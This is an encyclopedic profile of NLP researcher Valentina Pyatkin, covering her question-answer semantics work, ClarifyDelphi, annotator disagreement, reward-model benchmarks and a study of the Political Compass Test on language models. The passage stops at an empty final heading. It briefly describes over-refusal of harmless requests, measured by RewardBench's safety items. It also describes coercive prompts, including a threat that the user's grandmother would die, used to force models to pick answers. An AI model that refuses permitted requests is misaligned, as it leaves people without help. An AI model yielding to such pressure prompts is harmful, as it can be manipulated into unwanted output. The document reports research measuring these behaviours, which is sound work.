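# Valentina Pyatkin: Career and Research, from Question-Based Semantics to Open Post-Training

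## Who is Valentina Pyatkin, and what positions and honors has she held?

Valentina Pyatkin is a researcher in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. She works mainly on post-training, which teaches a model that only predicts text to follow instructions and behave as intended. After a PhD at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, she became a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and at the University of Washington. More recently, she has also worked in Zurich on the Swiss language model Apertus. She wrote or co-wrote at least 46 papers between 2017 and 2025, according to *Valentina Pyatkin* on the bibliography site CSAuthors.

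Pyatkin's work matters to people who train language models partly because they can reuse it. She is a core contributor to Tülu, Ai2's series of openly documented post-training recipes, and has worked on OLMo, Ai2's family of fully open models. These come with their training data, code and recipes as well as their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nathan Lambert, who worked with her on both projects, argues in *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, that building recipes in public lets researchers elsewhere ask very specific questions about training, more than Ai2 could answer alone.

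Pyatkin has also studied where the usual methods fail. In *From Instructions to Interaction*, a talk at Stony Brook University, she argues that the models developers use to score answers often score one answer clearly higher when human judges are split. She also reports that most language models overfit to a small set of instructions about the form of an answer and do badly on unfamiliar kinds of instructions.

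### Education and doctoral research

Pyatkin lists a BA from the University of Zurich and an MSc from the University of Edinburgh on her homepage. Her first publication, in 2017, was a paper with the Edinburgh linguist Bonnie Webber for the student workshop of a European computational linguistics conference. It is about making a program recognize how joined verb phrases are related. In "she missed the train and took a taxi", the "and" marks a consequence, but in another sentence it might mark a sequence or a simple addition. Linguists call such a link between two statements in a text, whether cause, contrast or condition, a discourse relation. Pyatkin returned to discourse relations in her doctoral work. She also worked with Webber again, on a 2025 paper about how a reader knows which group a superlative like "the tallest" refers to when the group isn't stated.

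Pyatkin took her doctorate in computer science at Bar-Ilan's natural language processing lab, supervised by Ido Dagan and Reut Tsarfaty. With Dagan she worked mostly on representing the meaning of sentences as questions and answers. *QADiscourse* (Pyatkin, Klein and colleagues, 2020), the first such paper on discourse, recast discourse relations as question-answer pairs so that annotators without expert training could label them. Tsarfaty also co-authored that paper and worked with her on problems outside the question-answer line, including how to interpret abstract structures that people describe in informal language and, in 2021, how to detect whether a text presents an event as possible, plausible or desirable.

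Pyatkin and both her supervisors worked with Vera Demberg and colleagues on two studies of crowdsourcing, in 2022 and 2023. The first examined how the selection and training of workers affect the discourse labels they produce, and the second examined the biases that task design introduces. The studies can be read as early work on the question, which she has pursued since, of how much disagreement among annotators comes from the annotators themselves and how much from what researchers asked them to do.

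During the doctorate she visited the University of Washington's language processing group, did a research internship at Google and interned twice at Ai2.

### From Ai2 to Zurich

Schmidt Sciences' *Valentina Pyatkin* lists a 2022 postdoctoral fellowship hosted by Ai2 and the University of Washington, which suggests that she began her postdoctoral work that year or soon after. She also held the title of Young Investigator at Ai2.

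Biographies differ on who advised her there. The one for her February 2025 talk in California, *Training Precise Language Models for Imprecise Humans* (Pyatkin, 2025), lists only Yejin Choi. The Stony Brook biography, apparently the later of the two, lists both Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Choi. Her publications explain the difference, since the two advisers are associated with different parts of her work.

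Choi co-authored Pyatkin's research on social and moral judgment, including *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that asks a question when the right moral verdict depends on context the user has not supplied. Other papers with Choi from the same years model the plurality of human values and test whether language models can infer a general rule from examples. Hajishirzi was the last-named author, usually the senior researcher, on the 2023 Tülu 2 paper and on the main Tülu and OLMo papers that followed. Pyatkin was therefore still naming Choi alone more than a year after she began collaborating with Hajishirzi.

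Lambert came to Ai2 from Hugging Face in October 2023 with experience in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is trained to favor those that earn a reward. RewardBench, a 2024 test of the models that score answers, lists him and Pyatkin as its first two authors; Lambert calls it the first evaluation of its kind. He wrote in Interconnects that in summer 2024 he began gathering colleagues for a large post-training project, which became Tülu 3. Pyatkin is one of seven researchers who share equal credit for it.

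Sources list different current positions for her. On her homepage, she lists only the posts at Ai2 and Washington and says she is looking for a faculty job, but the newest item there is from March 2025. According to the Stony Brook biography, she is also affiliated part-time with the ETH AI Center in Zurich, where she mentors students and works on post-training for the Swiss AI Initiative. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, describes Apertus as a fully open language model developed within that initiative by ETH Zurich, the technical university EPFL and partner institutions. The Apertus team page of April 2026 listed her as a research engineer for post-training.

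*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, April 2026) also lists her affiliations as the ETH AI Center and Ai2, and she shares senior authorship with Imanol Schlag of ETH. She was therefore working with both institutions in April 2026, the latest month for which there is a dated record. It is not clear whether the engineer's title means a larger role than her earlier part-time one.

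By that time several of her collaborators were leaving Ai2. Ali Farhadi, its CEO since July 2023 and a co-author of the OLMo 2 paper, resigned in March 2026. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, which is hard for a nonprofit to fund. Later that month, Microsoft recruited Farhadi and Hajishirzi, who were both to keep their University of Washington professorships, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. People familiar with Ai2's finances told GeekWire that its main funder was moving from general yearly support to funding individual proposals, and would probably favor applied projects over open foundation models. The funder replied that Ai2's work and mission were unchanged. Lambert then said farewell in an essay; Play Podcasts dates the audio version to June 2, 2026. He wrote that he had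 not gotten another large post-training project started after OLMo 3, and that fully open post-training recipes were falling further behind those of the leading companies. Peter Clark, who had written a 2022 paper on figurative language with Pyatkin, became interim CEO and still held the post in May, according to Ai2's *Newsletter archive*. Ai2 still works on language models, and in October it presented new work on open ones at COLM, a language modeling conference.

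### Honors and service

Two of her honors are paper awards from the August 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, a study of how researchers test language models for values and opinions, won an Outstanding Paper Award. She was the third of its seven authors. The first OLMo paper won the Best Theme Paper Award, which is for work on a subject that the conference picks for the year. That paper has 43 authors, so the award is little indication of any one author's contribution.

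The other two honors are personal. Ai2 named her its Outstanding Intern of the Year for work during her doctorate. The 2022 fellowship was the Israeli Women's Postdoctoral Award of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The Schmidt postdoctoral award mentioned in her talk biographies seems to be the same one. In March 2024 the German Academic Exchange Service also paid for a research visit to Saarbrücken, Stuttgart and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems.

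Her service to the field follows her research interests fairly closely. She co-organized the UnImplicit workshop in 2022 and 2024, and a workshop on socially responsible language modeling at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. She was internal communication chair for ACL 2024 and tutorial chair for EMNLP 2025, both large conferences in the field.

### How a language model is made

Most of Pyatkin's recent work concerns the later stages of building a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word or piece of a word throughout an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. A model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning this way, but it only continues text. If a user types a question, it may well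 continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Post-training starts from there, usually with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same kind of next-word training, but only the words of the answer count towards the error, so the model learns to respond rather than to write prompts. People or a stronger model can write the examples. Limozin and colleagues, for instance, used about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

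Imitation shows the model one acceptable answer to each prompt, but not which of its own answers are better or worse. For that, developers use preference data, in which a person or a model has judged which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. They can use this data to train a reward model to score answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model.

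Both routes depend on the judgments, which are not always reliable. A request such as "write something about my city" leaves out the length, tone and purpose, so two sensible people can prefer different answers. This is called underspecification, which means that a request or text lacks the information needed to settle what is meant or which answer is right. In her California talk, Pyatkin described a spectrum with preference judgments at the underspecified end and, at the other, instructions so exact that a program can check whether an answer follows them.

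Developers can do without a reward model when a program can check a model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model is rewarded when its answer passes the check. The program might compare the result of a calculation with the known solution, or count whether a summary stays under a hundred words. The method can fail on hard problems, because a model that never produces a correct answer gets no reward to learn from.

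This is one reason developers usually put SFT first. Limozin and colleagues measured how much the order matters by comparing SFT followed by RLVR with newer methods that mix imitation and reinforcement in the same training. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta with little mathematical training, reinforcement learning after SFT began at about 60% of the possible reward, while the mixed methods began near zero and improved slowly.

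Earlier papers had reported that mixing the stages works better. Limozin and colleagues traced much of that apparent advantage to two bugs in widely used training software, which had weakened the SFT results those papers used for comparison. The more serious bug made the program use only the first portion of each batch when updating the weights. With both bugs fixed, a mathematics model's average score after SFT alone rose from 48.3 to 54.0 on one set of tests. The full sequence reached 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. That mixed method still scored higher on tests of science and general knowledge, at 62.5 to 59.9. The team re-ran only two of the five mixed methods and used published scores for the rest. The case for keeping the stages apart is therefore strong in mathematics but less settled in other subjects.

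## How did her early research use questions to represent meaning?

Programs that learn to analyze meaning need sentences that people have labeled. Labeling semantic roles and discourse relations normally takes trained experts. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in an event, such as who acted or what was affected. A discourse relation is the way two pieces of text are connected, such as cause and result. Annotators of the Penn Discourse Treebank, a large collection of English newspaper text, choose discourse relations from a three-level hierarchy with labels like "Contingency.Cause.Result". They first have to learn long guidelines, which makes the work slow and expensive.

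In 2015 Luheng He, Mike Lewis and Luke Zettlemoyer proposed QA-SRL, a way around this for semantic roles. For "Mary bought a book yesterday", a worker writes the question "Who bought something?" and the answer "Mary". The question replaces the label, so the worker doesn't need to know that linguists call Mary the agent, and any reader of English can check the pair. Pyatkin's doctoral work extended this idea, first to the relations between whole statements and then to information that a text leaves out.

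### Writing a discourse relation as a question

Pyatkin, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *QADiscourse*, put one statement in the question and the other in the answer. The opening words of the question give the relation. Workers choose from 17 fixed openings, which cover most of the relation types in the Penn treebank. Some examples:

| Relation | Question opening |
|---|---|
| Cause | What is the reason...? What is the result of...? |
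| Condition | In what case...? |
| Concession | Despite what...? |
| Contrast | What is contrasted with...? |
| Time | Before what...? After what...? While what...? |
| Substitution | Instead of what...? |

A program first cuts a sentence at punctuation and at connecting words such as "if". In each piece, it marks the last verb in a run of verbs. In "It could hit Hawaii if it stays on its predicted path," it marks "hit" and "stays". If a piece starts with a connecting word but has no verb, as in "because of the rain", the program marks a noun or adverb instead.

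A worker then decides how the marked words are related, picks "In what case" and completes the question with words from the sentence, giving "In what case could it hit Hawaii?" The worker also copies the answer, "if it stays on its predicted path", from the sentence. Workers may make small changes for grammar. The question and answer together record a condition, and the position of the two statements shows which one depends on the other.

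Workers can write a causal relation as a reason or as a result, and the scoring treats the two as the same. They can also write several question-answer pairs about the same two statements. In one newspaper sentence, a man joins a company's board and fills a vacancy left by a death. The treebank's experts had marked only the cause, while the workers recorded both the cause and the order of events.

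The scheme leaves out plain conjunction, where "and" only adds one statement to another, because workers have no natural question to ask about it. Conjunction accounts for about 70% of the relations in joined verb phrases, the subject of Pyatkin's first paper.

The workers were not experts. Pyatkin and colleagues picked the best performers in two trial tasks and trained them in two rounds of about an hour each, with 42 slides of guidelines, 30 practice tasks per round and personal feedback. The eleven who finished wrote 16,613 question-answer pairs for 9,047 sentences from Wikinews and Wikipedia. Annotating a sentence in the training portion cost about 37 cents. In the portions meant for testing, two people worked on each sentence and a third judged their pairs, which raised the cost to about 50 cents per sentence.

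To measure quality, the researchers had separate three-person teams label the same sentences. The teams' pairs covered much the same text, scoring 87 out of 100 for overlap, but only 65% of the matching pairs had the same kind of opening. People evidently agree more readily that two statements are linked than on how.

A comparison with the treebank on 60 sentences gave a similar result, with 60% of the matched pairs expressing exactly the relation that the experts had chosen. The workers missed 15 relations that they could have expressed, but found 36 sensible ones that the experts had not marked. Agreement with labels that Pyatkin wrote herself for 25 sentences was higher, at 80% on the openings, but the sample was small and she had helped design the scheme.

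The team also trained a first program to produce such pairs. One model predicts the openings that suit each marked word, a second writes the rest of the question, and a third finds the answer in the sentence. The program scored 84 on covering the right text, and 67% of its matching pairs had the right opening. These scores overstate the program's accuracy, although they look close to human agreement. Only half of its predicted openings were correct overall, and when the researchers read 50 of its pairs, they judged 24 to be right.

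### How the task shapes the labels

When workers label text by writing ordinary language, the wording of the task may influence what they write. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues tested this with Vera Demberg's group at Saarland University in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023). They used about 1,200 pairs of neighboring sentences with no connecting word between them, drawn from parliamentary speeches, novels, Wikipedia and the Penn treebank. Ten workers labeled each pair by writing a question and answer. Ten others inserted a connecting word, then chose a less ambiguous one from a list, such as "consequently" for a result. This time the team selected workers with a short test instead of training them at length, which its 2022 study had found to be a good compromise between quality and cost.

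The two methods shared at least one label for 88% of the sentence pairs, counting only labels with two or more votes. They produced identical sets of labels for 6%. The questions came slightly closer to the expert labels on Wikipedia text, and the connecting words did on treebank text. The researchers suggest this is because each method's inventors had developed it on the kind of text where it did better.

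Asking workers to insert a linking phrase between two sentences biases them towards results and concessions. "Despite this" fits almost anywhere, so workers often chose it where the experts saw a contrast. Some inserted "as a result" where it made sense within one of the sentences but did not describe the link between the two. Judged against the expert labels, workers wrongly marked 187 links as results with this method, compared with 110 when they used questions.

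The question method has different weaknesses. Openings that begin with a connecting word confuse people. In one passage, a man leaves the house and then gets into his car, and most workers wrote "After what he left the house?" They probably meant "What did he do after he left?", but the resulting label puts the events in the wrong order. Workers can also build a question around a single phrase, which makes the next sentence look like a detail about that phrase. No opening fits conclusions based on the speaker's own beliefs, which are common in political speech. The method is also slow. Labeling 20 items took about 20 minutes, compared with 7 using connecting words, but the method also identifies rare relations that have no common connecting word.

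Pyatkin and colleagues recommend rewording the confusing openings, for instance as "What happens after...". They also recommend combining the methods by labeling everything with connecting words and then using questions only for the items marked as results. In a simulation, this raised the share of items that matched at least one expert label from 85% to 91% on Wikipedia text and from 57% to 60% on treebank text.

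The biases also carry over into models. Models trained on connecting-word labels always did worse when tested on question labels, and the change of method lowered their performance more than a change of genre did. Such biases also appear between two methods that both use connecting words. In *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung and Demberg (2024) compared two ways of inserting connecting words, using more than 130,000 annotations. Workers who could write any word gave less varied labels than those who had to choose from a list.

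### One toolkit, and its uses today

QADiscourse was part of a larger program at Bar-Ilan. QA-Nom, another 2020 paper that Pyatkin co-wrote, applies role questions to nouns that describe events, such as "confrontation". In *QASem Parsing*, Klein, Hirsch and colleagues (2022) then combined QA-SRL, QA-Nom and QADiscourse in one tool that turns a sentence into a set of questions and answers. They acknowledge that expert labels may still be better for tasks that need fine or strictly defined distinctions. In *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable*, Pyatkin, Sadde and colleagues (2021) pursued the same goal without questions. They replaced linguists' terms for possibility and obligation with plain ones, such as "rules and norms" for "deontic", and tied each label to the event it describes.

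Researchers now use such pairs mainly to check what models write or what they have learned. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) breaks a model's summary into question-answer pairs and compares each pair with the source. "A man died of measles" becomes one pair about who died and another about how. If the source doesn't establish the cause of death, only the second pair fails, which shows where the summary went wrong. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses QA-SRL to test how much language models learn about semantic roles from predicting text alone.

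Other work extends the method beyond English. In *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) translate Hebrew, Russian and French sentences into English, run an English QA-SRL program on them and carry the questions and answers back into the original language. They train a small model for each language on the output. These models were about as good as GPT-4o at finding the participants in an event, and clearly better at producing the right question about them, scoring 52 to 58 against 38 to 47. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's best models. Davidov and colleagues leave discourse relations for future work.

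### Asking about what a text leaves out

All these methods record what a text contains. In *Asking It All*, Pyatkin, Roit and colleagues (2021) set out to build a system that could also ask about what is missing. Given a passage and a word for an event, the system generates questions about every role the event could have. For "The tourists will arrive in Mexico at noon", it asks who will arrive and when, but also where they will arrive from and why. An earlier sentence might hint at where they set out, and the passage may never give the reason for the trip.

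Such a system is hard to train directly because almost all the questions in existing collections are answered in the text. The team split the job into two stages. The first finds a general question for each role in PropBank, a standard inventory of semantic roles. They matched PropBank roles with QA-SRL questions in 543,000 cases, then stripped the questions of tense, negation and other details that don't affect the role. For example, "What will be fixed?" and "What won't be fixed?" both become "What is fixed?" For each role, they kept the question that best helped a question-answering model find known answers. For the place where someone wins, "where does something win?" is better than "what does someone win at?", which could also refer to the contest.

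In the second stage, a language model fits the general question to the passage by restoring the tense and replacing "someone" and "something" with the actual participants. For example, "where does something bring something?" might become "Where did the pilot bring the plane?" The model only rewords the question, so it works whether or not the passage contains the answer.

In the main human evaluation, workers matched 72% of 1,210 questions to the intended role. They rated the questions 4.25 out of 5 for grammar and 4.05 for making sense in context. On a sample of news and other text, the two-stage system's questions matched the intended role 78% of the time, compared with 51% for a single model trained to write the questions in one step.

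The difference came mostly from roles that the sentence did not state explicitly, where the figures were 64% and 25%. The single model wrote slightly more natural questions, but it often defaulted to asking something the text answered. In 64% of cases it used the same question for at least two roles, compared with 6% for the two-stage system. The two-stage system's most common error was inserting the wrong participant. On two smaller collections made to study unstated roles, people gave the expected answer to only half of its questions.

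### Asking the question that matters

*Asking It All* treats every missing role alike, but in moral questions some missing facts matter much more than others. Offering someone a cup of coffee is kind if the person is a colleague and irresponsible if the person is a toddler, while the time of day hardly matters. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to ask for the facts that matter. Pyatkin did this work with researchers at Ai2 while still at Bar-Ilan, and it appeared at ACL in 2023.

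The system relies on Delphi, an earlier model trained on 1.7 million examples of what people find acceptable. Delphi takes a short description of an action and gives probabilities that it is bad, ok or good. Training then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a question about a situation.
2. A second model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual judgment and one that should weaken it.
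3. A third model merges each answer with the situation into a single description.
4. Delphi judges both descriptions, and the question earns a higher reward the further apart the judgments are.

The reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If P_w is Delphi's judgment with the weakening answer, P_s its judgment with the strengthening answer and M the average of the two, then

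r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s) = ½ Σ P_w log(P_w / M) + ½ Σ P_s log(P_s / M)

where each sum runs over bad, ok and good. With logarithms to base 2, the reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the question is "Who did you offer it to?" and Delphi gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the toddler and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for the colleague (these numbers are invented). The average is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). Each sum is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.45), or about 0.45, so the reward is also about 0.45. For "When did you offer it?", the two judgments might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which give a reward of only about 0.01.

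Reinforcement learning makes questions of the first kind more likely. It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate questions written by people, five for each of 6,425 situations. A penalty keeps the new model close to that starting point. The team adapted this procedure from a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions. Pyatkin was therefore using a central method of post-training before she began working on general-purpose models.

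For the human evaluation, workers read questions about 500 new situations. They first gave their own moral judgment, then said whether they could think of an answer that would support it and one that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 for questions that allowed both, compared with 0.37 for a system that always asked "why" and 0.34 for the same question model without reinforcement learning. Workers thought of supporting answers much more easily than reversing ones, with scores of 0.73 and 0.47.

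One of the comparisons shows the risk of relying on Delphi. A simpler system wrote questions with 14 different first words and kept the one that produced the widest split in Delphi's judgments. It outperformed ClarifyDelphi when measured by Delphi's judgments, with 33% of answers reversing the judgment compared with 25%, but it scored only 0.35 in the human evaluation. A question can change Delphi's judgment without giving a person any reason to reconsider. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that Delphi's probabilities are not always reliable and that a system trained on them can inherit Delphi's errors.

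Delphi also produces the first verdict a user sees and every revised one, so its inconsistency and limited cultural awareness affect the finished system as well as its training. Most of the people who produced the data for both systems lived in the United States. The human scores are the stronger evidence that the training improved the questions, because they don't depend on Delphi's verdicts.

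## What has she found about disagreement, reward models and the values of language models?

ClarifyDelphi was trained using the outputs of another model, which were sometimes wrong. Much of post-training has the same weakness, because it relies on a reward model trained on the judgments of people who often disagree. In several papers since 2024, Pyatkin and her co-authors have examined what happens to that disagreement.

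### From two scores to a probability

To train a reward model on preference data, developers need a formula that turns the scores of two answers into a prediction about people's choices. Most use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

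Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose two of four annotators prefer A and two prefer B. The right prediction is 50%, so the scores should be equal. If A scored 2 points higher, the model would be predicting that almost nine people in ten choose A. Training penalizes this gap because each judgment adds log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) to the error. With the gap, a vote for A adds 0.13 and a vote for B adds 2.13, so the average is 1.13. With equal scores, the average is 0.69.

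That correction works only if the training program receives all the votes, but developers usually keep only the majority's choice. The program then treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. The error keeps shrinking as the gap widens, even past the gap of about 0.4 that a three-to-two vote justifies. In reinforcement learning, a wider gap pushes the language model harder towards the majority's choice.

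### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with Pyatkin as last author, examined how common such divided votes are and what causes them. The team obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets that had been public only as combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found that 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

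The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
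| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are sensible readings of the request. The shares are approximate because the three researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately. Even so, errors account for a minority of the cases, which weakens the case for the usual practice of treating dissenting votes as noise.

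The team trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each collection and tested them on about 500 new pairs. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model gave the answer it favored an average probability of 79%. The average was 80% on divided pairs and 82% on those where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. On HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less confident about divided pairs than agreed ones, at 72% compared with 75%. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice lowered the model's confidence on both kinds of pair, but still didn't separate them.

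Part of the trouble is that one number can't represent a split. If half the annotators rate an answer 5 and half rate it 1, its average is 3, the same as for an answer that everyone finds mediocre. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a spread as well as an average. In one version, each answer's reward is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The difference between two answers is then also normal, with

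mean = μ_A − μ_B and variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for the fact that people tend to rate similar answers alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the share of annotators who chose it.

In an example with invented numbers, two answers have means that differ by only 0.2. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 65% of people will call it a tie and fewer than 1% will strongly prefer either answer. If the standard deviation is 1.5, it predicts that 19% will strongly prefer the first answer and 13% the second.

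The team measured how well each method ranked pairs that divided annotators above pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. The new model scored 0.62 and 0.58, and it predicted individual annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did. Another version, which predicts how annotators' ratings will spread over the five points of the scale, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 with slightly lower accuracy. These gains are modest, and a developer who used such a model to remove divided pairs from the training data would also remove many that people agree on.

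### When a language model is the judge

Developers also use language models to compare answers directly, especially when testing finished systems. Zhang and colleagues found the same overconfidence in these judge models. On MultiPref, a judge model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed, in 57% of pairs compared with 65%.

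The judge also favored certain ways of handling requests. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When a request was underspecified, it gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.5 out of 10, and answers that asked the user what they meant an average of 6.9.

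The researchers used their rating-spread model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test Pyatkin helped create from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. Eight of the 50 were underspecified. In six of those, one of the tested models asked for clarification, and it lost five times. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the larger comparison. Zhang and colleagues recommend that test designers remove divisive prompts or score them separately.

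### Testing the reward models

Reward models' accuracy on earlier test sets tended to level off at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed. The first *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by pairing each prompt with a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one that was worse for a reason people could check, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher.

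The items fall into four main categories. Chat has fairly easy comparisons between good and poor answers. Chat Hard has trick questions, some with a rejected answer that reads well but responds to a slightly different prompt. Safety tests whether a model scores refusals of dangerous requests highly without rewarding refusals of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The overall score averages the categories, with older preference test sets added at half weight.

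*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a competing test, reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse performance by the language models trained with them. Many of RewardBench's prompts also came from tests that developers use on finished language models, so a reward model could do well on both simply because its developers had trained it on similar material. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced RewardBench with *RewardBench 2*, a harder test based mostly on previously unpublished prompts.

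| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,985, mostly from existing tests | 1,865, about 70% unpublished prompts from real users |
| Answers to each prompt | One right, one wrong | One right, three wrong (except in Ties) |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Categories | Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, Reasoning | Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math, Safety, Focus, Ties |

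When RewardBench 2 came out, leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They had particular trouble judging whether an answer followed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

The Ties category tests how reward models score equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model should not strongly favor any of them. It must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring right answers. A model that gives "red" 9, "green" 5 and "brown" 4 meets the first condition but fails the second. Reinforcement learning with those scores would do more to make the language model say "red" than to stop it from saying "brown".

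How well RewardBench 2 scores predict results depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

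Benchmark scores were less reliable for predicting how useful a reward model would be in training. The team used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but those that scored anywhere from 50 to 69 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had started from a different model than the one in training or had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in other reward model benchmarks. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

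*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 to test methods for judging answers. It leaves out the Ties category, the only one that tests whether a model treats equally good answers alike, because those items don't fit a format in which the judge picks one best answer.

### What a political test measures

If a reward model favors one side of a divided question, the language model trained on it may learn to take that side too. It is therefore important to know which opinions language models express, and many researchers have used questionnaires to find out. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the most popular one, the Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The test taker chooses between two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. The answers determine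 the test taker's position on an economic and a social scale.

In 10 of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, researchers had instructed the models to pick an option. Röttger, Pyatkin and their colleagues removed that instruction and tried 10 models. Four of them, Zephyr and three versions of GPT, never gave a usable answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave usable answers for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of the unusable answers, 63% contained arguments for both sides.

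The researchers tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to claiming that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no usable answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the instructions included threats.

The next experiment changed only the wording of the opening question. When asked how it "perceives" the statements, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When told to "state your opinion", it scored −3.2 and −4.4, which is further left and more libertarian. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14.

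Finally, the team asked for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, both models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, and neither switched the other way. This one-way pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement. The researchers conclude that claims about a model's politics should be limited to the setting in which it was tested.

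The test still has some value despite these results. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording of the multiple-choice question, so their general leaning was more stable than their exact position. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. It uses the test as a consistent basis for comparing models but acknowledges that a fixed set of options can't capture open-ended reasoning.

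### Politics in ordinary writing tasks

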